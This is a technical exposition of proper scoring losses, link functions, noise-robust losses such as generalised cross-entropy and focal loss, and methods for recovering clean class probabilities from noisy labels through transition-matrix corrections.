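The right-hand side is the height at η of the tangent to the graph of H at q. For cross-entropy, H is the entropy, which has height 0.325 and slope −2.197 at q = 0.9. Moving 0.2 to the left along the tangent, to η = 0.7, raises the height by 0.439, which gives 0.765 as before.

A concave curve lies on or below its tangents, so the expected loss can't be less than H(η). The excess loss is the vertical gap at η between the tangent at q and the curve. If H is strictly concave, the gap is zero only at q = η, so the loss is strictly proper. If part of H is straight, the tangent at any point of that part runs along all of it, so when η is in that part, every prediction there has the same expected loss. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) states that a proper loss for two classes is strictly proper exactly when H is strictly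 concave.

The hinge loss has H(η) = 2 min(η, 1 − η), which rises in a straight line to a peak at η = 1/2 and then falls in a straight line. The bend at the peak separates the classes, and because the sides are straight, η = 0.51 and η = 0.99 get the same score.

Savage's result also works in reverse, so any concave function generates a proper loss. For example, H(q) = q(1 − q) has slope 1 − 2q, and the formula gives squared error, with a loss of (1 − q)² when the label is class 1 and q² when it is class 0. With more than two classes, a tangent plane replaces the tangent line. Bao and Takatsu prove the general version, taking care to handle losses such as cross-entropy that become infinite when the label is a class with zero output.

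### Links, with softmax as an inverse link

Networks compute logits, but proper losses take probabilities as input. A link function maps a probability η to a score s, and its inverse maps the score back to a probability. A proper composite loss applies the inverse link to the score and then applies a proper loss to the resulting probability. For two-class logits, the link is ln(η/(1 − η)) and its inverse is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

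Softmax does the same for K classes. Adding a constant to all K logits leaves its output unchanged, so we can fix the last logit at zero, which leaves K − 1 free logits. The link then maps a probability vector η to the logits ln(η_k/η_K). For the ambiguous photograph, this gives the logits from the opening section, 1.61, 1.39 and 0. Cross-entropy on softmax outputs is therefore a strictly proper composite loss, so it satisfies the first premise.

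Reid and colleagues use this split to show that the proper loss determines which probabilities are best, while the link affects only how easy they are to find. For each proper loss they define a canonical link, equal to minus the slope of H, which makes the loss convex in the scores. For cross-entropy this is the link just described, which is why the slopes in the opening section were so simple.

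Converting scores to probabilities with the wrong inverse link gives wrong probabilities, even when training has worked perfectly. Zhang shows that for the exponential loss used in boosting, e^(−ys), the best score is half of ln(η/(1 − η)). For η = 0.9 that is 1.10. The correct inverse, 1/(1 + e^(−2s)), returns 0.9, but the ordinary sigmoid returns 0.75. The same mistake is easy to make with modern networks, because nearly all of them end in a softmax whatever loss they use. With focal loss or generalised cross-entropy, the best softmax outputs are generally not the class probabilities.

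For some losses, no inverse link correctly converts scores to probabilities. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, prove that a link can make a loss strictly proper only if different values of η never share a minimising score. Under the hinge loss, all values between one half and 1 share the score 1, so no link can make it strictly proper. Fitting a logistic regression to the scores of a support vector machine, a common remedy, can help in practice because a limited model trained on finite data leaves some spread in the scores. At the ideal solution that spread is gone, so no later step can recover η from the score.

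### Reid and Williamson's theorem

The hinge loss shows that classification calibration doesn't imply strict properness. Reid and Williamson proved exactly how these properties are related for two classes by generalising the decision to thresholds other than one half. Choosing the more probable class means checking whether η is above one half, but a doctor may order a scan when the probability of disease exceeds 0.1, and someone cleaning a dataset may recheck every label whose class probability falls below 0.05.

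A loss on probabilities is classification-calibrated at a threshold c between 0 and 1 if, whenever η differs from c, any output q equal to c or on the opposite side of c from η has an expected loss that exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed positive margin. The ordinary definition is the case c = 0.5. A loss is classification-calibrated at every threshold exactly when it is strictly proper.

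One direction follows from the tangent picture. Suppose the loss is strictly proper and η lies above c. An output q at or below c has an expected loss equal to the height at η of the tangent to H at q. Because H is concave, this height falls as q rises towards c, so the lowest expected loss on the wrong side is at c. The tangent at c still lies above H at η because H is strictly concave, so every output on the wrong side exceeds the minimum expected loss by at least that positive gap. The same argument applies with the sides reversed when η is below c.

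Conversely, suppose the loss is calibrated at every threshold. For any output q other than η, some threshold c lies strictly between q and η. Since q is on the wrong side of c, its expected loss exceeds the minimum by at least a fixed margin, so q cannot be a minimiser. If the loss has no upward jumps at single points, the minimum is attained, and it must be attained at η.

If minimizing a loss correctly determines whether η exceeds each possible threshold, it also determines η. A measure of confidence needs all these thresholds, but classification calibration in its usual sense covers only the threshold of one half. Strictly proper losses cover every threshold, so they are already classification-calibrated. Classification calibration therefore adds nothing to the argument of Berthon and colleagues, because it doesn't yield a confidence without properness.

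### How far the outputs can be from the truth

Strict properness fixes where the minimum is. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives the distance from it. Let the L1 error be the sum over classes of the absolute differences between p_k and η_k. Then

(L1 error)² ≤ 2 × Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The divergence is the excess cross-entropy, so averaging over inputs turns a bound on the excess into a bound on the error in the probabilities. If the average excess is 0.02 nats, the mean squared L1 error is at most 0.04, and the root-mean-square L1 error is at most 0.2. The error for any one class is at most half the L1 error, so its root-mean-square is at most 0.1. Mey and Loog show that the constant cannot be improved. If the true probability is 0.5 and the output is 0.6, the divergence is 0.0204, the bound on the L1 error is 0.202, and the actual L1 error is 0.2.

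Changing the loss would not help much. Bao and Takatsu prove that strict properness is necessary and sufficient for a bound of this kind to shrink to zero with the excess loss. They also prove that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, the error in the probabilities cannot in general shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss, so halving the guaranteed error requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter of its value.

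An average excess of 0.02 can hide large errors on a few inputs. For example, a network that is exactly right on 96.4% of inputs but outputs 0.25 instead of 0.75 on the rest has this average. By Mey and Loog's argument, the output can be off by more than 0.5 on at most 4% of inputs, and by more than 0.2 on at most a quarter. Those limits are loose for finding wrong labels, which may make up only a few per cent of the data.

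Small absolute errors in the output can also cause large errors in r. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, a label is more likely right than wrong once its noisy posterior exceeds 0.043. If the noisy posterior for the given label is 0.025, the label is correct with probability 0.11. But if the network outputs 0.06 for that label, with the other nine outputs in the right proportions, the formula gives 0.65, even though the excess loss is only 0.014 nats.

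A more basic difficulty is that the excess can't be observed. A test set gives the average loss, and the excess is that loss minus a minimum that depends on the unknown η. Suppose every input in one population belongs to class 1 with probability 0.7. In a second population, 70% of inputs certainly belong to class 1 and 30% certainly don't. A network that outputs 0.7 for every input has an average loss of 0.611 on both populations, but its excess is zero on the first and 0.611 on the second. With one label per input, the loss alone doesn't reveal which population the data came from. If another network reaches 0.55, the first network's excess is at least 0.06, but failing to find a better network doesn't prove that the excess is small.

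Noisy test labels make this worse. Suppose that each input's true class is certain, that labels flip symmetrically between two classes, and that a network's loss is 0.52 on test labels with the same noise. If 20% of labels flip, the minimum possible loss is 0.50, so the excess loss is 0.02 and the bound on the L1 error is 0.2. If only 15% flip, the minimum is 0.42, the excess is 0.10 and the bound is 0.44. Certifying that the outputs are accurate therefore requires knowing the noise rate, which many methods estimate from those same outputs. Several independent labels for the same input would help, since their disagreement gives a separate estimate of the entropy.

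### Conditions on labels, models and data

The minimiser of a proper loss matches the distribution of the labels used in training, unless a method such as forward correction changes the loss to compensate. Selecting examples changes that distribution. In the earlier two-class example, 62 of 100 similar inputs had the label 1, so the ideal output was 0.62. If a cleaning step discards the 38 labels that scored below one half, only label 1 remains and the ideal output for the next round of training is 1. The loss is still proper, but the remaining labels no longer come from the distribution of interest.

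Mey and Loog prove that, with a suitable strictly proper composite loss and unlimited data, the model with the lowest loss in a family gives the true probabilities if and only if the family contains them. Otherwise, training leads to the closest approximation in the family, and the loss determines what counts as closest. For example, if a model must give the same output for two equally common inputs with η = 0.9 and η = 0.5, training it with cross-entropy leads to an output of 0.7.

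Zhang gives a more extreme example, in which a coin lands heads with probability 0.999 and only two models are available, one that gives heads probability 1 and one that gives it 0.1. The first is far better for most purposes, and squared error would select it. But its expected cross-entropy loss is infinite because tails will eventually come up, so with enough data, training with cross-entropy selects the second. Two losses with the same ideal minimiser can therefore select very different models when none of the available models matches that minimiser. Large networks are flexible enough that this condition seems the least worrying of the three, although Zhang notes a related problem: the logistic loss requires very large scores when η is close to 0 or 1, and infinite ones when η is exactly 0 or 1.

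With finite data, the usual theory assumes that the model family is not too complex. The excess loss then typically shrinks like the ratio of the family's complexity to the number of examples, raised to a power between one half and 1. Mey and Loog combine such bounds with the square-root relation above to get rates for the probabilities. Halving the error in the probabilities takes sixteen times as much data when the power is one half and four times as much when it is 1. *On Excess Risk Convergence Rates of Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) similarly bounds a network's excess logistic loss, then uses classification calibration to convert the result into a bound on the error rate of its decisions. A network large enough to fit any set of labels has a complexity comparable to the number of examples, so bounds based only on the size of the family are of little use for such a network.

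Results for large networks also have to use the training procedure. In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) study networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss for two classes. They prove that, however random the labels are, the expected loss approaches its minimum if training stops early and the data, network width and training time grow together. The sigmoid outputs then approach the true class probabilities, or the noisy-label probabilities η̃ if some training labels are wrong.

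This does support the third premise, that the trained network is close to the minimiser, but the sizes involved are far from those used in practice. If we ignore constants and the effect of the input dimension, reaching an excess of ε takes about 1/ε² examples and, on general data, a width of about 1/ε⁸, even when the right stopping point is given. For ε = 0.02, that is 2,500 examples and 39 trillion hidden units. The required width is much smaller when the labels are nearly deterministic, and the figures come from the proof technique, so real networks may need far less.

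Ji and colleagues also give a reason to stop training early. They consider rules for inputs on a line that fit every training label and keep the same sign between neighbouring points with the same label. When labels are random, no such rule reaches the minimum loss, however much data there is. With 20% of labels flipped at random, both labels are wrong in about 4% of neighbouring pairs, and the rule gives the wrong answer everywhere between those points. They don't claim that the same holds for every network that fits its data, and some rules that fit every label do better when inputs have many dimensions.

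*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies a simpler model, logistic regression with more parameters than examples. Gradient descent approaches both the best decisions and the true probabilities if it is stopped early. If it runs to convergence, it may still approach the best decisions, but its probabilities are poor and its expected loss on new data is unbounded.

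## Noise-robust losses whose outputs are not class probabilities

Cross-entropy meets the first premise, but it gives wrong labels a lot of influence. The loss on one example, −ln p_ỹ, grows without limit as the output for its label approaches zero. A wrong label with an output of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the total loss, as much as 135 correct labels with outputs of 0.95. Many researchers therefore train on noisy data with a loss that limits this influence. For most of these losses, the outputs that minimize the expected loss are still highest for the most probable class, but they are not the class probabilities.

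### The symmetry condition

A loss is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the network outputs. Papers on noise-robust losses usually define mean absolute error as 1 − p_ỹ, where p_ỹ is the network's output for the given label. This loss is symmetric because the outputs sum to 1, so the total is always K − 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric. With two classes, its total is 1.39 when the outputs are (0.5, 0.5) and 2.41 when they are (0.9, 0.1).

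Under symmetric noise with flip rate ε, the noisy posterior is ε/(K − 1) + bη_k, where b = 1 − εK/(K − 1). Multiplying by the loss for each label and summing over labels gives

expected loss on noisy labels = Cε/(K − 1) + b × expected loss on clean labels.

The first term doesn't depend on the network, and b is positive as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K, so the same outputs minimise both sides. This holds even if the model family is limited, and we don't need to know the noise rate. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, note that the guarantee extends to class-conditional noise only under stronger assumptions, including that the best classifier has zero loss on clean data. Ambiguous inputs violate that assumption. For the cat, dog and fox photograph, minimising mean absolute error gives "cat" on clean labels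 and "dog" on our imperfect annotators' labels.

The symmetry condition helps in practice. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on two sets of inputs, one labelled positive, of which 65% was actually positive, and one labelled negative, of which 45% was actually positive. On a spam dataset, the logistic loss reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 73%, while the symmetric sigmoid and unhinged losses reached 81% and 84%. The Savage loss, which has an upper limit but isn't symmetric, reached only 74%, so limiting the loss was not enough.

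### Why the probability disappears

Because a symmetric loss is insensitive to label noise, its best output can't be used to recover the class probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9. If 40% of labels flip, the noisy posterior is 0.58. The loss has the same best output before and after the flips, so an input whose clean probability is 0.58 must also get that output. For any two probabilities above one half, some flip rate turns the larger into the smaller, so all probabilities above one half share the same best output. By the same argument, with more classes the output doesn't determine how far the class probabilities are from uniform.

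The expected mean absolute error is 1 − Σ η_k p_k, which is lowest when the network puts all the probability on the class with the largest η_k. Clean posteriors of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) therefore both lead to the output (1, 0, 0).

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that with two classes the best score under any classification-calibrated symmetric loss is M × sign(η − ½), where M is the score at which the loss is lowest. Their table compares it with other losses, where z is the score multiplied by the label, +1 or −1:

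| Loss | Formula | Symmetric | Best score | Recovers η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − z)² | no | 2η − 1 | yes |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | no | ln(η/(1 − η)) | yes |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^(2z))² | no | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | yes |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | no | ±1 | no |
| Ramp | (1 − z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | yes | ±1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | yes | ±1 | no |
| Unhinged | 1 − z | yes | ±1 | no |

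The ±1 entries for the three symmetric losses are for scores restricted to between −1 and 1. Without that limit, the best scores for the sigmoid and unhinged losses grow without bound in magnitude.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that every loss splits, uniquely up to constants, into a symmetric loss and a term that is the same for all labels. Subtracting the average loss over all labels leaves the symmetric part. Squared error on softmax outputs equals Σ p_k² + 1 − 2p_ỹ. The subtraction removes the sum of squares, which doesn't depend on the label, and leaves a loss equivalent to mean absolute error. This moves the minimum of the expected loss from p = η to an output that gives probability 1 to the most likely class. The same subtraction turns cross-entropy into a multiclass unhinged loss, which is linear in the logits and has no minimum.

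A symmetric loss can still rank inputs when applied to pairs, comparing the score of an input labelled positive with that of one labelled negative. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, explain that the sigmoid and ramp losses then lead to the correct ranking by class probability, whereas the hinge loss does not. Their 2019 paper proves that wrong labels leave the best solution unchanged. This method ranks inputs by clean posterior without giving probabilities, and that ranking can differ from a ranking by label confidence.

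### Between cross-entropy and mean absolute error

Mean absolute error is hard to train with because its gradient is small when the label's output probability is low. The slope of the loss with respect to the label's logit is −p_ỹ(1 − p_ỹ), against −(1 − p_ỹ) for cross-entropy. At the start of training with 100 classes, every output is about 0.01, so the slope is about a hundred times smaller than cross-entropy's. In Toner and Storkey's tests with 20% symmetric noise, mean absolute error reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 77% for cross-entropy, but only 50% against 80% on EMNIST, a handwritten character dataset with many more classes.

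Generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p_ỹ^a)/a, approaches cross-entropy as a falls to 0 and equals mean absolute error at a = 1. It depends only on the output for the label. For any such loss ℓ(p_ỹ), the expected loss is Σ η_k ℓ(p_k), where η_k is the true probability of class k. At the best output, moving a little probability from one class to another can't lower this sum, so η_k|ℓ′(p_k)| must be the same for every class. The true probabilities are therefore proportional to 1/|ℓ′(p_k)|.

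For cross-entropy, |ℓ′(p)| is 1/p, which gives η = p. For generalised cross-entropy it is p^(a−1), so

η_k is proportional to p_k^(1−a), and p_k is proportional to η_k^(1/(1−a)).

With a = 0.7, the exponent is 10/3. If two classes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio between them rises from 1.5 to 1.5^(10/3) = 3.86, so the outputs are 0.79 and 0.21. For the ambiguous photograph, whose clean posterior is (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), the outputs are (0.68, 0.32, 0.003).

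The same rule covers symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a multiple of mean absolute error to cross-entropy to give −ln p_ỹ + A(1 − p_ỹ). Despite its name, it doesn't satisfy the symmetry condition. Its steepness is 1/p + A, so the best outputs are p_k = η_k/(λ − Aη_k), where λ makes them sum to 1 and generally has to be found numerically. The inverse is simpler because η_k is proportional to p_k/(1 + Ap_k).

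| Loss | True probabilities are proportional to | Output if the true probability is 0.6 | Output if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | p_k | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, a = 0.7 | p_k^0.3 | 0.79 | 0.999 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy, A = 8 | p_k/(1 + 8p_k) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 (discussed below) | p_k/φ(p_k) | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Mean absolute error | no inverse | 1 | 1 |

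The outputs are for two classes. With three or more classes, cross-entropy is the only proper loss that depends on the label's output alone, as Bao and Takatsu recall, so any other loss of that form distorts the probabilities to some degree.

For generalised cross-entropy, the inverse map raises each output to the power 1 − a and rescales the results to sum to 1. This is the same as multiplying every logit by 1 − a before the softmax. Generalised cross-entropy is therefore a proper composite loss for which the ordinary softmax is the wrong inverse link.

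The map stops being useful well before a reaches 1. At a = 0.9, a true probability of 0.8 gives an output of 0.999999 and a true probability of 0.9 gives 0.9999999997. The inverse works only if training gets these digits right, but the loss barely penalizes errors in them. If the true probability is 0.9 but the output is the one that corresponds to 0.8, the expected loss rises by 0.037 under cross-entropy, 0.0035 at a = 0.7 and 0.0000004 at a = 0.9. At a = 1, both true probabilities give the same output.

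### A noise model inside the loss

Toner and Storkey interpret these losses more favourably. They show that generalised and symmetric cross-entropy both equal a proper loss applied to f(p) instead of p, where f is a fixed, non-linear function on probability vectors. This has the form of forward correction, with f in place of the transition matrix. In their reading, f describes how annotators turn clean class probabilities into the probabilities of observed labels. For generalised cross-entropy with a = 0.7, f(0.79) = 0.60, so a class with clean probability 0.79 appears as the label 60% of the time. f leaves a probability of 1 unchanged, which means that annotators never mislabel clear inputs. Mean absolute error has no such f, because many different probabilities lead to the same output.

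If real annotators behaved like f, the network's outputs would be the clean posterior. But researchers usually choose a and A for accuracy, so f would match the annotators only by chance. It doesn't match symmetric noise, for example, where even clear inputs get wrong labels. With a = 0.7 and two classes, the ideal output for an input whose clean probability is 0.6 is 0.79 if the labels are clean, 0.69 if 20% of them flip and 0.57 if 40% flip.

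When an input's class is certain, the distortion can bring the output closer to the clean posterior. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the noisy posterior of the true class is 0.6. Minimising expected cross-entropy gives an output of 0.6, while generalised cross-entropy with a = 0.7 gives 0.998, much nearer the clean posterior of 1. Sarkar (2026), in *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, trained small networks on about 1,080 images of handwritten digits with this kind of noise and tested them on clean labels. Expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.39 for cross-entropy, 0.04 for symmetric cross-entropy, and 0.03 for generalised cross-entropy and mean absolute error. These are averages over five runs on one easy dataset. They don't show that the outputs are class probabilities,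 since an ideal network trained with mean absolute error would be fully confident in every prediction, even when the class is uncertain.

The accident doesn't extend to label confidence. In the earlier example with two classes and 20% flips, the label 1 is correct with probability 0.90 and the label 0 with probability 0.63. Generalised cross-entropy gives ideal outputs of 0.84 and 0.16, compared with 0.62 and 0.38 for cross-entropy. Its output for label 1 is closer to the true probability, but its output for label 0 is much further away. Filtering labels by these outputs would therefore make class 0 labels even more likely to be discarded.

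### Focal loss

Focal loss, −(1 − p_ỹ)^γ ln p_ỹ, distorts in the opposite direction. It is meant for unbalanced classes, as in object detection, and shrinks the loss on examples that the network already classifies well. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* that it is classification-calibrated for every γ, because the outputs that minimize its expected value keep the classes in order of probability. They also prove that it is strictly proper only when γ = 0, where it reduces to cross-entropy.

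The equal-steepness rule again gives the inverse. The true probability η_k is proportional to p_k/φ(p_k), where

φ(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ(1 − p)^(γ−1) p ln p.

With γ = 2 and outputs of 0.7 and 0.3, φ is 0.240 and 0.996. The ratios p/φ are 2.92 and 0.30, and dividing the first by their sum gives a true probability of 0.91 for the first class. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that whenever the largest output lies strictly between 0.5 and 1, it is below the true probability of that class. When there are many classes and the largest output is small, it can instead be above the true probability.

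Even so, other researchers have found that networks trained with focal loss can be better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain this by two errors that cancel. Large networks tend to be overconfident because they fit training labels that put all the probability on one class, and focal loss makes the ideal output underconfident. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit this account, since networks that overfitted more needed more underconfidence, and so a larger γ. The best-calibrated setting was γ = 0 for a network of 8 layers, γ = 1 for 20 layers and γ = 2 for 110 layers. With a tenth of the training data, the best setting for the 110-layer network rose to γ = 3.

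The cancellation also explains why the exact inverse can make calibration worse. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, it did so by removing the underconfidence but leaving the overconfidence. On SVHN, a larger set of house-number photographs, the inverse improved calibration. Focal loss without the inverse did worse than cross-entropy on most of 30 datasets. A value of γ that balances the two errors on average gives little assurance about any single output.

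### Losses that are both robust and proper

A strictly proper loss cannot be noise-tolerant in the exact sense of the symmetry condition, because its best output on noisy labels is the noisy posterior, which differs from the clean one. The predicted class may still be the same. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* places cross-entropy in a family of losses whose ideal decisions are unaffected by symmetric noise. A bounded proper loss can limit the effect of individual wrong labels when training on finite data, but its target is still the noisy posterior.

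Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, develop such losses from a family of distances between probability distributions, with two parameters, β and λ. When λ = 0, the loss is

Σ p_k^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) p_ỹ^β,

which amounts to squared error at β = 1 and, apart from a constant, approaches cross-entropy as β falls to 0. For β between 0 and 1 it is both bounded and strictly proper. Jana and Ghosh also limit the damage from symmetric noise. For squared error with ten classes and 20% flips, training on noisy labels raises the best achievable clean loss by at most 0.26, on a scale from 0 to 2.

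Their theorem that the true probabilities are optimal covers the whole family, but it concerns the distance to the full label distribution. Training data usually has one label per input, and for most values of λ other than 0, the true probabilities do not minimise the average loss over single labels. For example, at β = 0 and λ = −0.5, the training loss is a rescaled generalised cross-entropy with a = 0.5, and its optimal output for a true probability of 0.6 is 0.69. Setting λ = 0 is therefore the better choice when the outputs need to be probabilities.

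Many different settings of a network's weights produce identical outputs, so the weights need not converge as data accumulates. In *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026) show that the outputs can still converge to the true probabilities, provided that the network can represent them and its weights stay within fixed limits. They set out the argument for the two-class log-likelihood, which is ordinary cross-entropy. Like other results of this kind, theirs keeps the network's size fixed as the data grows.

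Properness did little to help networks estimate the clean posterior in Sarkar's experiment. The study's two new losses are bounded and strictly proper, but their calibration errors against clean labels were 0.35 and 0.36, not far below that of cross-entropy. This is expected from the theory, since a network that has learned the noisy posterior is underconfident about clean labels.

Much other work on robust losses deliberately gives up class probabilities. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) builds on asymmetric losses, a broader family than symmetric losses. By definition, whenever one label is more common than any other, the output that minimizes an asymmetric loss gives that class probability 1. Hu and Ma assume that every input has one certain class, and under that assumption this output equals the clean posterior. If classes overlap,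 or if the aim is to know how often annotators err, the output contains nothing useful beyond the predicted class.

### Getting a probability back

For generalised cross-entropy with a moderate a, symmetric cross-entropy or focal loss, the inverse map takes negligible computation and needs no extra data. It is exact only at the minimiser, so it works best with plenty of data and a modest network. After training on noisy labels, the corrected output estimates the noisy posterior, so recovering the clean posterior or label confidence still requires the transition matrix.

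Recalibration instead fits a map from outputs to observed frequencies on held-out examples, so it can correct for imperfect training as well as for the loss. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, can exactly undo the distortion from generalised cross-entropy, where that number is 1/(1 − a), but not the distortion from focal loss. In a simulation by Charoenphakdee and colleagues with known class probabilities, temperature scaling left a large gap that the closed-form map removed. No recalibration helps when a symmetric loss is minimised exactly.

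The held-out labels may also be wrong, and recalibrating on them then gives the noisy posterior at best. *LWCal* (2026) tries to reduce this effect by giving less weight to held-out examples with a high loss. But a high loss can also come from a correct label on a hard input, and down-weighting those examples makes the network look more reliable than it is.

When the aim is label confidence, it is usually better to train a separate network with cross-entropy and keep the robust one for predictions. The ideal output of the cross-entropy network is the noisy posterior itself, which the formulas for r start from, so there is no a, A or γ to undo. This requires a second round of training, and each example needs a score from a network that did not train on it, so that the network has not memorised the label it scores. Robust losses also need this held-out scoring. Hu and Ma show generalised cross-entropy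 gaining accuracy quickly on CIFAR-100 with noisy labels and then, under several kinds of noise, losing some of it as the network fits the wrong labels.

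## Recovering true-label probabilities from noisy labels

The second premise is that the network learned from correct labels. When some labels are wrong, training with cross-entropy leads the network to estimate the noisy posterior η̃, and the clean posterior η has to be recovered from it. If the transition matrix T is known exactly, this takes only algebra. But noisy labels alone don't determine T, so every method that estimates T from them relies on an additional assumption.

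### Which outputs can be noisy posteriors

In the two-class example with 20% flips, η̃ = 0.2 + 0.6η, so η = (η̃ − 0.2)/0.6. An output of 0.62 maps back to 0.70, the correct clean posterior. An output of 0.9 maps to 1.17, which is not a valid probability. The true η̃ always lies between 0.2 and 0.8, because a fifth of the labels are flipped even for inputs whose true class is certain.

With more classes, η̃ is a weighted average of the rows of T, and the clean probabilities are the weights. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, describe the possible noisy posteriors as the convex hull of the rows, which is the set of all such averages. With three classes, this is a triangle with the rows as corners. Our cat, dog and fox annotators give the label "cat" to a photograph that is certainly a cat only 60%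 of the time, so no photograph can have a noisy posterior above 0.6 for "cat". A vector can still lie outside the triangle when every entry is within the range for its class. For example, (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) meets all three ranges, but solving for the clean posterior gives dog a probability of −0.375.

Plain cross-entropy training doesn't constrain a network's outputs to this region. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama trained a small network on points from three Gaussian clusters and found many outputs outside it. The overconfidence was much worse with noisy labels than with clean ones. An output outside the region means that the output doesn't equal η̃ or that T is wrong, and rounding 1.17 down to 1 hides the error without correcting it.

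Inverting T also magnifies ordinary errors in the network's output. An output error of 0.03 becomes an error of 0.05 in the clean posterior when 20% of labels are flipped, and 0.15 when 40% are flipped.

### Forward correction

Forward correction builds T into the loss instead of using its inverse to correct the outputs afterwards. It treats the softmax output p as an estimate of the clean posterior and compares Tᵀp with the observed label ỹ, so the loss is −ln (Tᵀp)_ỹ. If the network outputs (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) for the ambiguous photograph, Tᵀp is (0.35, 0.57, 0.08). The loss for the label "dog" is then −ln 0.57 = 0.56, compared with −ln 0.40 = 0.92 under plain cross-entropy. Since p comes from a softmax, it can't contain impossible probabilities such as 1.17.

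Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, prove that if T is invertible and the loss is proper composite, the same logits minimise both the expected corrected loss on noisy labels and the expected ordinary loss on clean labels.

For the proof, fix an input. Its observed labels have distribution η̃, and the corrected loss scores Tᵀp against them. Because the loss is strictly proper, its expected value is lowest only where Tᵀp = η̃. Since η̃ = Tᵀη and T is invertible, the only solution is p = η. The logits that give p = η also minimize the expected uncorrected loss on clean labels. Patrini and colleagues make the same argument by treating Tᵀ as part of the link function, which makes the corrected loss another proper composite loss.

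The minimum is at Tᵀp = η̃ because the loss is proper, and the result fails for losses that aren't. If we replace cross-entropy with mean absolute error, the expected corrected loss is linear in p, so the output that minimises it gives one class probability 1. For the ambiguous photograph that class is "dog", even though T is exact and "cat" is more probable. Generalised cross-entropy also fails. With a = 0.7 and a noisy posterior of 0.62, its expected loss would be minimised at Tᵀp = 0.84. With 20% flips Tᵀp can't exceed 0.8, so the minimising output is 1 instead of the true 0.70.

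### Backward correction

Backward correction changes the loss values instead of the predictions. It computes the loss for every possible label and multiplies that list by the inverse of T. With two classes and 20% flips, the corrected loss for label 1 is 1.33 times the ordinary loss for label 1 minus 0.33 times the ordinary loss for label 0. Patrini and colleagues prove that, for any network output, the average corrected loss over noisy labels equals the average ordinary loss over clean labels. This is stronger than the forward result, which concerns only the minimiser, and it holds for any loss, proper or not.

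The negative weight causes a problem on individual examples. If the network outputs 0.9 for class 1, the corrected loss is −0.63 when the label is 1 and 3.03 when it is 0. Their average, with weights 0.62 and 0.38, is 0.765, exactly the clean loss for an input with η = 0.7. But a training set usually has only one label per input. For an input labelled 1, the corrected loss falls without limit as the output approaches 1, so a flexible network can keep lowering it by becoming more confident. Feng and colleagues leave backward correction out of their main analysis for this reason.

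Patrini and colleagues compared the two corrections on CIFAR-10. They changed 60% of the labels in some classes, for example from truck to car, and used the exact T. A 32-layer network reached 54% accuracy with plain cross-entropy, 74% with backward correction and 88% with forward correction, against about 90% without added noise. The theorem still applies when most labels in a class are wrong, because it requires only that T be invertible. These were single runs of moderate length, and with longer training forward correction can lose its advantage even when T is exact, as the next section explains.

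### Why noisy labels don't determine T

Both corrections need T, but even unlimited noisy data determines only η̃, which combines T with the clean posterior. Training a network to learn both therefore has more than one possible solution. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama describe these solutions as pairs of matrices whose product is T. The first matrix is the noise left in the network's outputs, and the second is the estimated transition matrix.

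In the pair (identity, T), the outputs are the clean posterior and the estimate of T is correct. In the pair (T, identity), the outputs are the noisy posterior and the estimated matrix is the identity, which means that no label is wrong. Both pairs reproduce η̃ exactly, so they have the same loss at every input. There are usually many solutions in between. For example, flipping labels with probability 20% is equivalent to flipping them with probability 10% and then again with probability 12.5%, so a network could leave the 10% flips in its outputs and attribute only the 12.5% flips to the annotators.

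For the two-class input with noisy posterior 0.62, each assumed flip rate leads to a different clean posterior:

| Assumed flip rate | Clean posterior |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.80 |
| 38% | 1.00 |

Other inputs narrow the range of possible flip rates. If some input has a noisy posterior of 0.8, the flip rate can't exceed 20%, because a higher rate would give that input a clean posterior above 1. A lower rate is still possible, so the data give only an upper bound. The methods below mostly assume that the true flip rate equals this bound.

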